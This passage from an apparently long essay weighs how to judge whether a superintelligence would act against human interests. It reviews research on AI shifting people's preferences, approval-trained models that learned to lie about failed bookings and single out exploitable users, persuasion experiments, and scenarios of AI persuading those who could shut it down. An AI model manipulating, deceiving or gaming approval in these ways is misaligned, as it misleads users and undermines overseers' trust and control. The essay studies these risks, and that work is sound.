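that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given where both are now and what the AI does. Each θ has its own reward function. The same event can therefore have two different scores, and the AI's actions help to determine which θ the person ends up with. If no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach, the model alone doesn't determine what the AI should do.

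In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but he would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the AI tries to maximize the total of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it. Showing him the theories loses 100 at the first step, recovers it at the second and gains 100 at every step after that. If the AI plans at least three steps ahead, it will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

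Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that nobody can undo. If the change leads to a higher long-run average score than any policy without it, an AI that maximizes the total of the scores people give at each moment will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead. Making the AI short-sighted doesn't solve the problem, because some bad influence raises scores immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system uses more of it.

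They then compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise.

| Notion | What the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's score, as the person judges it at that moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The whole course of events, as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The whole course of events, as the person would have judged it at the start | The AI may lock in old preferences, or make people miserable in their name |
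| Natural shifts reward | Events as judged by the preferences people would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those preferences, and some bad influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each moment's score, but without altering how preferences develop | There may be almost nothing the AI is allowed to do |
| Myopic reward | The next step's score only | Quick tricks still pay, and the AI is less capable |
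| Privileged reward | Events as judged by one set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and the AI may still lead people away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | The best policy among those that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only such policy |

Initial reward can lead an AI to hold people to their original wishes even after they change their minds, though it sounds safest because the AI seems to have no reason to alter those wishes. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he objects. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts work,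 it will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to have doubts.

Unambiguous desirability avoids these results by giving every possible version of the person a veto. In the example of A and B, suppose doing nothing scores 5 by both sets of preferences. A fails because the changed people would give it only 3, and B fails because present people give it only 1. So the AI must do nothing, even though A and B would each delight one of the two groups.

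The examples are simple, and they show that each notion can fail, not how often it would. They assume that the AI knows exactly what people want and how their wants would change, which makes the result stronger, because even perfect knowledge doesn't remove the difficulty. Still, parents and teachers help people whose preferences are changing, usually in acceptable ways and without any theory of how to do it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI could do the same. They also point out that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because the judges rate an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

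### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A ban on all influence would include teaching. Persuasion by evidence and argument gives people reasons to weigh for themselves, while manipulation changes what they believe or want by bypassing or exploiting their judgement.

One way to tell honest persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the method would still work if the listener knew about it. Flattery usually works less well once the speaker explains why they are using it, while a sound argument works just as well. Another is to ask whether the method would work equally well for a false conclusion. If an AI can convince people of anything, its success in convincing them is no evidence that it is right.

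Many cases are less clear. An AI might give twelve accurate facts in favour of a policy and leave out the three against it. A barrister does this openly, and an opponent supplies the missing facts, but a trusted adviser who does it exploits that trust. An AI might also make accurate claims faster than anyone can check them, so that people give in because they are tired.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could give this person a false belief by convincing them that the forest is scrubland. It might instead press them, without saying anything false, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view, which would misdirect their influence even though their mind hasn't changed. The paper doesn't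 treat deference as a harm in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. It treats deference as harmful when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values.

AI can also improve people's judgement. According to the forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, AI is likely to make manipulation more effective, but it could also greatly improve education and help people find and understand information. So if AI changes many people's minds, the result could be a better-informed world.

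A superintelligence might never need to do anything that looks like manipulation to change people's minds. Suppose that honest argument could lead people to several different opinions, depending on which arguments they hear first and which they never hear. An AI that could predict which opinion each selection of arguments would produce could choose the opinion it wanted people to reach, while making only sound arguments. No single conversation would be objectionable, but the AI would have decided what humanity came to want. Neither of the two tests would detect this, except perhaps if people learned how the AI had chosen its arguments.

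### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if training rewarded it for winning their approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. Repeated rounds of training strengthened the behavior that had earned a thumbs up.

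Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the user it had succeeded. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, because those users rated encouragement highly. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else.

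Standard safety measures helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on public tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour. When another model screened out bad conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began asking users whether they really wanted to travel.

Williams and colleagues designed the scenarios so that manipulation would be rewarded, and no real people took part. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can make a model manipulative when it rarely was before, but not how often this happens in commercial training. Williams and colleagues also note that paid judges are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual judge.

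A 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for those that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that were not really their own. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

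These figures measure risk, and signs of actual harm were rarer. In about 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, that a user had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values, often with regret afterwards. The true rates are probably higher, because the method detects harm only if it shows in the same conversation. People often hand over their judgement without any pressure. The model rarely invented falsehoods, and more often agreed too readily with what users already suspected or gave them the moral verdicts and ready-made messages they had asked for.

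Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their values. The approval test fails in practice because people who don't recognise a harm may be grateful for it instead of complaining.

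Training on such ratings could repeat what Williams and colleagues found, but won't necessarily. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, a system that scores answers during training, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so on these prompts ordinary training signals did little to encourage or prevent them.

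### How much conversation changes opinions

The largest experiments measure how far an AI can move people's views when researchers tell it to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged about nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

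The models persuaded people mainly by supplying information. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, and few people can check 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation. The inaccuracies don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

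Tailoring arguments to the individual added about 0.4 points, less than many people feared. In a smaller experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to short debates with a human or GPT-4. Some of these opponents had personal details about the person they were debating. When one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with personal details beat humans 64.4% of the time. The article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The experiment still supports the claim that GPT-4 can out-argue ordinary people, but it doesn't show that personal details are the reason.

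By 2026 AI could also persuade people more effectively than experts could. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested recent models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

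When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it could write, not from a deeper understanding of what persuades people.

Persuasion with a hidden motive is harder to study. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested chatbots that covertly steered people who had asked for everyday advice. People's beliefs moved by about 16 points on average with both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But that average counts movement in either direction and includes conversations without manipulation, so we can't tell from it how much the steering contributed.

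### From chatbots to a superintelligence

None of these experiments involved a system close to superintelligence, and simple extrapolation doesn't predict complete control over opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that ten times more computing power in pretraining adds 1.59 points to a model's persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling the 15.9-point effect through computing power alone would take ten tenfold increases, or ten billion times as much. For single messages, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports an even weaker benefit from size. Psychology may also limit how far anyone can be persuaded.

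Later training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A superintelligence could also discover methods of persuasion that no current model uses, and a trend fitted to current models can't predict their effect.

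The experiments also give the AI very little time. A superintelligence might advise the same person every day for years and supply much of what that person reads. It could change people's circumstances as well as their opinions. But participants usually heard only one side, whereas people outside the experiments can consult friends, critics and rival AI systems. How much this protects them depends on whether the rival systems are independent of the superintelligence and about as capable.

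A good track record is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), conversation with an assistant persuaded people 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a fixed hint. An assistant that had been helpful in the past was more persuasive than an unhelpful one, but this effect depended on people getting feedback about their answers. People can get such feedback on quiz questions and most office work, but not on an irreversible decision about humanity's future.

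An AI that wanted to take control might need to persuade only the people who could shut it down, or enough voters to win an election. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the various groups of humans. Those were ordinary policy questions, and people would probably be harder to persuade to give up control of their future. But given these results, it's unsafe to assume that public resistance would stop a superintelligence.

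All these results concern what AI can do when someone tells it to persuade, or what it learns when training rewards approval. They show that people's approval after an AI has acted is poor evidence that it didn't change their minds, but not that a superintelligence would want to change them. A forecaster could count approval only if people would still give it after learning exactly how the AI had won it. That test is better, but it relies on what people would think if they knew more rather than on what they actually think.

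## Which human interests the outcome is judged by

What people would think if they knew more is only one possible standard. A forecaster has at least five to choose from.

- Present perceived interests are what people alive now believe to be good for them and want to happen, mistakes included. An outcome conflicts with these interests if people would reject it when asked about it today.
- Corrected interests are what the same people would want if they knew the relevant facts, including what would follow from getting their wish. The correction changes their beliefs but not what they want for its own sake.
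- Idealised interests are what people would want if they knew more and had reasoned well. Here their final goals can change too.
- Welfare is how well people's lives go, whatever they think of them.
- Fair process concerns how people came to accept an outcome. It condemns force and manipulation and accepts any outcome that people reach without them.

Two examples from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) show the difference between correcting people's wishes and idealising them. In the first, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. If someone tells him it is actually in box B, he will ask for that box instead. In the second, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. To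 say that Fred doesn't really want Steve dead, we have to predict what sort of person he would become, which is much harder than correcting his mistake about the diamond.

Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone might, on reflection, want not to become paperclips but still disagree about the best pizza toppings. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point that the AI would use to find out what kind of AI humanity wanted, if any.

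Philosophers had similar ideas much earlier. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article co-written by the user crazy88, traces them from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. In an ideal-adviser theory, what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to do. The theory relies on advice because the two versions of you need different things. For example, if you want to see a film, you should look up the times, but your fully informed self already knows them.

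*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984), the usual starting point on welfare, divides theories of self-interest into three kinds. Hedonistic theories judge a life by how happy it is, and desire-fulfilment theories judge it by how far people get what they want. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. Theories based on desire lead back to the question of which desires count, so only simple hedonism and objective lists judge a life independently of what people want.

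### Five cases

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. Suppose a superintelligence grants a wish like this. By present perceived interests, the verdict depends on how the question is worded, because Midas wants the golden touch but would say no if asked whether he wanted to starve. A forecaster using this standard should therefore ask about the life people would end up with, not the wish that leads to it. The outcome is bad by the standards of corrected interests, idealised interests and welfare. It is acceptable by the standard of fair process as long as the AI hid nothing, but not if the AI foresaw the starvation and kept quiet, since it would then have exploited Midas's ignorance.

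Suppose that a superintelligence had arrived in 1700, in a society whose free members approved of slavery, and had left slavery in place. Present perceived interests include those of enslaved people, who were the majority in some Caribbean colonies, but where they were a minority, a poll of the whole society could still have favoured slavery. Correcting factual errors would have changed the minds of people who believed that slaves were content, but not of an owner who knew that they suffered and didn't care. The AI probably fails by the standard of idealised interests, because it is hard to believe that most people would still have approved after reflecting well. It fails by the standard of welfare because slavery ruined the lives of the enslaved. It meets the standard of fair process if that requires only that the AI didn't change anyone's mind, but not if everyone affected must have a say,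 because slavery rests on force.

Approval can also result from hardship. People who can't escape deprivation may stop minding it, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Jon Elster compared it to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen argued that people's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well they are doing. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

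An AI that had left this village alone would have satisfied the women's present perceived interests. It would have failed to serve their welfare or their corrected interests, because they were wrong about their own health. They would probably have objected on reflection. It is unclear whether the outcome meets the standard of fair process, because unfair conditions shaped what the women accepted but the AI did not create those conditions.

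Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work. Jayamma knew this but didn't protest, because she thought nothing would change it. Her silence doesn't show that she preferred the lower wage, since she might gladly have taken equal pay if anyone had offered it. A survey should therefore ask people to choose between alternatives instead of asking whether they are content.

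Adaptation matters for forecasts about AI because it can change what people want without anyone persuading them. People who slowly lost control of their future might get used to it, and a survey fifty years later could find them satisfied.

In the next case, a superintelligence uses honest arguments to persuade people, over a century, to have digital successors instead of children. Nobody uses force, and the last human being dies old and content. Most people today would probably reject this outcome, so it conflicts with present perceived interests. Some of them may object only because they assume that the successors would feel nothing. If that is false, the outcome might be compatible with their corrected interests. Nobody knows what people would think on reflection. Under simple hedonism, the outcome may harm nobody, but it would harm many people under an objective list that includes having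 children. It meets the standard of fair process even though it ends the human species.

Some people would welcome AI successors to humanity. The economist Robin Hanson charges that people who worry about AI treat AIs as outsiders and want too much control over the values that steer the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this charge implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. If the successors' own interests count, the outcome may look much better, but then the question is no longer only about human interests.

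Finally, an AI might improve people's lives against their will. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from death, pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. This outcome is bad by the standards of present perceived interests and fair process. It is also bad by corrected interests, unless people object only because of a factual mistake. It could be good or bad by idealised interests, since people who thought it over might come to be grateful or might value their liberty even more. It is good by simple hedonism. Parfit's sample objective list includes loss of liberty among the things that may be bad for people, but doesn't say how much each item counts, so it doesn't settle whether the robots do more harm than good.

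### For and against present perceived interests

Researchers can find out people's present perceived interests by asking them today whether they want humanity to die out or lose control of its future. Nothing a superintelligence says later can change the recorded answers. This avoids the problem of siren worlds, which affects every test that relies on people's approval after an AI has had a chance to influence them.

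This standard also makes it harder to overrule people for their own good. Even Yudkowsky, who wanted a superintelligence to work out people's deeper wishes, thinks humans should rarely overrule one another on such grounds. In his view, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following that person's true will while the person protests. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. A superintelligence might predict people much better than a politician can, but that makes it trustworthy only if it is already on their side, which is what a forecaster is trying to estimate.

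The standard's weaknesses are that it counts people's mistaken preferences and could hold later generations to present prejudices. Nussbaum uses "subjective welfarism" for the view that all existing preferences count equally in politics. She objects that it rules out any radical criticism of unjust institutions, because people who accept an unjust wage would have no claim to a better one. She also rejects the opposite extreme, "platonism", which ignores what people want. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and wouldn't choose to go back.

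An AI could change people's minds so that they approve of what it has already done. Critics make a similar charge against programmes like the one in Andhra Pradesh, which they say brainwash women who already had their own ideas of what was right. But that programme made the women more discontented with their conditions, and someone seeking easy approval would be unlikely to do that. Anyone can also check whether clean water improved the women's health. A superintelligence that changed people's minds would be easier to trust if its effects could pass similar checks.

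Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He thinks something about humanity's future is guaranteed to horrify us, however good that future is. If so, people who judge by what they now see as their interests will sometimes condemn a good future. But bad futures horrify people too, so horror alone isn't enough to distinguish a good future from a bad one. It is probably a worse guide to unfamiliar customs than to mass killing, which people in both 1800 and 2000 had good reason to reject.

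### Wishes about how our wishes should change

A defender of present perceived interests can reply that people also have wishes about how opinions should develop. A mother may want her children to make up their own minds, and may want to learn from evidence herself without being drugged or deceived. An AI that froze her opinions or manipulated her would then violate her present perceived interests. This reply allows people to learn without requiring a theory of what they would want under ideal conditions.

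The reply works less well for a slaveholder of 1700. He may want his grandchildren to keep slaves and the law to silence anyone who argues against slavery. His wishes about how views should change are as prejudiced as his current views.

The two kinds of wishes can also conflict within one person. Someone might want free debate and also want their religion to last forever. If free debate would lead people to abandon the religion, present perceived interests don't determine which wish should take priority. We could always give priority to wishes about the process, but then we would be adopting fair process as the standard, and this person might object.

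Open debate can be slow even where people want it. The British Parliament did not abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833, so an enslaved person in 1700 would have gained nothing from a promise to let opinion develop freely. The reply answers much of the objection in a society that already values open discussion, but it does little for people whom that society harms in the meantime.

### When people disagree

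People's interests conflict, which is a problem for all the standards, including the idealised one. If an outcome counts as hostile whenever it goes against anyone's interests, every outcome is hostile, because eight billion people will never agree.

Majority preference doesn't always identify a best outcome. Suppose there are three possible futures, A, B and C. A third of people rank them A, B, C, from best to worst. Another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever future the AI brings about, two-thirds of people would have preferred the same alternative.

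Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would also consider how strongly and consistently people want things. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI would have a poor reason to make people eat it now, but perhaps a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake. Yudkowsky came to doubt that these rules belonged in the AI's starting design, because they might make later improvements too hard.

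The rule about prevention still helps define hostility, because people who disagree about the best future can agree about the worst ones. Few people want an AI to kill them, enslave them or take away their children's say in the future. A forecaster can count an outcome as hostile if the great majority of people would strongly reject it. This test won't settle every case, and it can neglect minorities, so severe harm to a minority should also count as hostile, even when most people don't mind.

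We also have to decide whose interests count. Yudkowsky considered an AI that gives each individual what that individual would want on reflection. A six-month-old baby may have no wish to grow into an adult human, so an AI that worked only from the baby's own mind might turn it into something else. Yudkowsky preferred to start from humanity's shared wishes, partly because humanity could later choose a more individual arrangement, while an AI that started with separate individuals could never switch to a shared one.

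### Objections to idealised interests

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that defining a person's good by fully informed preferences is unworkable. In their summary, crazy88 and a co-author divide the argument into four difficulties. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so a fully informed version of you at thirty might disagree with one at sixty. Second, some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may make it impossible to judge another fairly. Third, a fully informed adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but when all the memories returned, it might see those lives quite differently from when it lived them, and the experience might drive it mad. Fourth, an adviser used to near-perfection might decide that its ordinary self would be better off dead, as a person might feel about life after a severe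 brain injury.

Connie Rosati raised two related objections, which Norlin (1995) reviews. First, people may have no reason to care what their adviser thinks. Suppose someone bluntly lists their friends' faults. Their adviser would need empathy to understand fully how much this hurts, but if the person has none, they may not care what the adviser wants. Second, no single adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. It would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

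Using many advisers is one way to meet several of these objections. In a model inspired by Bostrom, versions of the same person who have developed in different ways form a parliament and settle their disagreements by voting and trading. None of them has to live every life. crazy88 and the co-author think this avoids Sobel's first three objections but probably not the worry about being better off dead. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, one reader replies that an adviser with such a wonderful life should recommend improving the ordinary person's life rather than ending it.

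Other replies set a lower standard for the adviser. In the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, gwern points out that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, which no system of ethics could provide. Norlin suggests an adviser who knows everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. Beaulieu (1997) responds to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by treating people's ideals about who they want to be as part of their motives, so that the ideals needn't be foreign to the person receiving the advice.

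These replies are good enough for many questions about hostility, because an adviser who can't rank a poet's life against an engineer's can still say that both are better than dying in a war with machines.

David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise wishes. We replace a watch's weak battery because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could never make the watch wrong. Likewise, if a person's wishes are what make things good for them, it is unclear why we should improve the wishes first. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information gives people a truer idea of what they are choosing. Someone comparing flavours of ice cream should first rinse out the taste of toothpaste, even if their own liking is all that makes a flavour best for them. This is a good defence of correcting people's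 beliefs but a weaker defence of idealisation, because long reflection may give people new values, whereas rinsing your mouth doesn't give you new tastes.

The result may also depend on the order in which people consider arguments. Suppose a woman thinks first about suffering and comes to care about little except ending it. When she later hears the case for liberty, it doesn't persuade her. If she had heard the arguments in the opposite order, she might have put liberty first. She knows the same facts in both cases and makes no mistakes in her reasoning. There are then two answers to what she would want on reflection. Asking which order she would choose on reflection doesn't settle which is right, because the two versions of her may choose differently.

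Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread", and says that an AI facing too much of it should leave the matter open or shut down instead of guessing. A forecaster can similarly leave a verdict open when the spread is too large. Suppose we could run humanity's reflection in 100 different orders, and 97 of them led it to reject extinction, but only 52 led it to reject digital successors. Extinction would then clearly conflict with idealised interests, but it would be unclear whether digital successors did.

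Nobody today can test whether humanity would agree to an outcome on reflection. An AI that had taken control could claim that humanity would have agreed, and people would have no independent way to check. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI went ahead. That would guard against some disasters, but the judge's prejudices could block a good future.

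### Desires that an AI creates

Parfit shows why it isn't enough to ask whether people are glad about how their lives turned out. In his example, someone stays at home with *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. But if they had gone to the party, they would never have regretted that either. If lack of regret proves that a choice was better, each evening was better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit instead compares how strongly the person would have preferred each evening after choosing it.

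A superintelligence could exploit that solution by creating strong desires. In another of Parfit's examples, somebody injects you with an addictive drug. You wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and you always have one. The drug itself is neither pleasant nor painful. If we judge your life by adding up satisfied desires, the injection improved it, because you satisfy a very strong desire every day. Parfit finds this implausible and proposes to count only "global" preferences, which are about your life as a whole or a large part of it. You never wanted to be an addict and you always regret it, so the injection did you no good if only global preferences count.

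But a superintelligence might be able to remove the regret as well. Your global preferences would then favour addiction, and we would need a reason to go by the ones you had before. An objective list can provide that reason, because it can count being manipulated or deceived as bad for people. Manipulation would then be bad for you even if the AI had changed everything you want. But someone has to write the list, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Parfit recalls Rawls's example of a man who knows that he could do important work in mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. An objective list may imply that he is mistaken about his own good, although he knows all the facts.

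### How the standard changes the probability

Suppose someone forecasts what a superintelligence would do, with the probabilities in the table below. The numbers are invented, and the table simplifies the harder cases to "yes" or "no". "Yes" means the outcome conflicts with human interests.

| What the AI does | Probability | Present perceived interests | Corrected interests | Idealised interests | Welfare | Fair process |
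|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills or enslaves people | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grants ruinous wishes | 5% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preserves an injustice that most people accept, knowing the facts | 10% | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honestly persuades people to accept digital successors | 10% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Improves lives against people's will | 20% | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
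| Does what people want, both now and on reflection | 35% | No | No | No | No | No |
| Total chance of conflict | | 50% | 55% | 35% | 45% | 40% |

Depending on the standard, this one forecast gives a risk of anything from 35% to 55%.

The table assumes that people would accept digital successors on reflection, but this is uncertain. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that people would reject them would add half of the 10% for that outcome to the idealised total, raising it to 40%. The estimate then combines a forecast about AI with a guess about what humanity would come to value. The figure for present perceived interests needs much less of this guesswork, because researchers can ask people about the outcomes now.

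The choice of standard matters more when the worst outcome is less likely. If we raise the chance that the AI kills or enslaves people to 90% and shrink the other rows in proportion, the totals range only from about 92% to 94% across the standards. If we instead lower that chance to 2% and enlarge the other rows, the totals range from about 20% to 45%, so the choice of standard can more than double the total.

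## Whether intelligence brings good values with it

Any forecast has to include some view of what a superintelligence would want. The most hopeful view, strong alignment by default, is that its intelligence would lead it to want good things, so AI needs no safety effort. People often do harm out of ignorance or confusion, and a superintelligence would be less ignorant and less confused than anyone who has ever lived.

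### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee good values. Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent of nearly any intelligence could "in principle" have nearly any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or calculating digits of pi forever. The thesis takes its name from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles, so you can move along one without moving along the other.

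Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His example is a man imagined by Parfit who cares about all his future pain except pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. That may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Defining intelligence more broadly, so that only good agents count as intelligent, would let someone call the thesis false, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from a system that was superb at planning and cared about nothing else.

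People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for three different claims.

- The possibility claim is that highly intelligent minds with bad goals could exist.
- The equal-likelihood claim is that a highly intelligent mind is as likely to have one goal as any other.
- The practical claim is that the methods people actually use to build AI are likely to produce highly intelligent minds with bad goals.

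Bostrom defends the possibility claim, but notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. The claim contradicts the view that anything clever enough to be dangerous must also be clever enough to be good. Someone who accepts the claim can still put the chance of a hostile superintelligence at 0.1% or 99.9%, because a possible outcome can have almost any probability.

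The equal-likelihood claim would give us a probability if it were true, but nobody builds AI by choosing its goals at random. An estimate therefore has to rest on the practical claim.

Bostrom remarked that an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This was reasonable if programmers were going to write the goal themselves, but it is doubtful for language models. Developers have no reliable way to give a model the single goal of counting sand, whereas training on human writing gives it a detailed grasp of human concerns without anyone having to define them.

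### The argument from moral truth

Some people expect a superintelligence to discover what is right, as it might discover a new theorem, and then act accordingly. Their argument depends on five premises.

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them.
4. That motive would be stronger than the superintelligence's other goals.
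5. Acting on the moral truth would serve human interests.

Philosophers have argued for centuries about the first premise, that there is moral truth to find, without settling it. If it is false, an AI can't get good values by finding moral truth, although it might still have them for some other reason.

The second premise is plausible if ethics resembles mathematics, where good reasoning is most of what you need. But understanding why cruelty is wrong may depend on something else, such as sympathy or having felt pain. Bostrom suggests that an agent could plan flawlessly and still lack a faculty it needs to fully understand moral facts. A superintelligence would also need a reason to look for moral truth. If its goal were to count grains of sand, it might study ethics only to predict what people will do.

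The usual objection to the third premise is that knowing what is right is different from caring about it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could believe every moral truth and have no desire to act on them. Everyday experience supports the objection, since plenty of people sincerely believe they should give more to charity and don't.

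A defender can reply that these people understand their duty only superficially, and that full understanding would motivate them to act on it. This reply makes the third premise easier to defend but the second harder, because the more "full understanding" involves, the less confident we can be that a system would reach it just by getting better at prediction and planning.

Bostrom's case doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Even if moral beliefs create some motive, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override it, in which case the fourth premise is false.

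The fifth premise deserves more attention, because the true morality might not favour humans, and a superintelligence that followed it could act against what people now see as their interests. Suppose morality requires creating as much happiness as possible, and the resources that keep one person alive could support a thousand digital minds, each just as happy. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then replace us. If morality instead includes a right not to be killed, the superintelligence would let us live. It might also conclude that our treatment of farm animals is a crime and stop us by force.

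Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 17% chance of being sound. The chance of hostility could still be lower than the remaining 83%, because a superintelligence might get acceptable goals from its training without discovering any moral truth.

### Minds that learn from human writing

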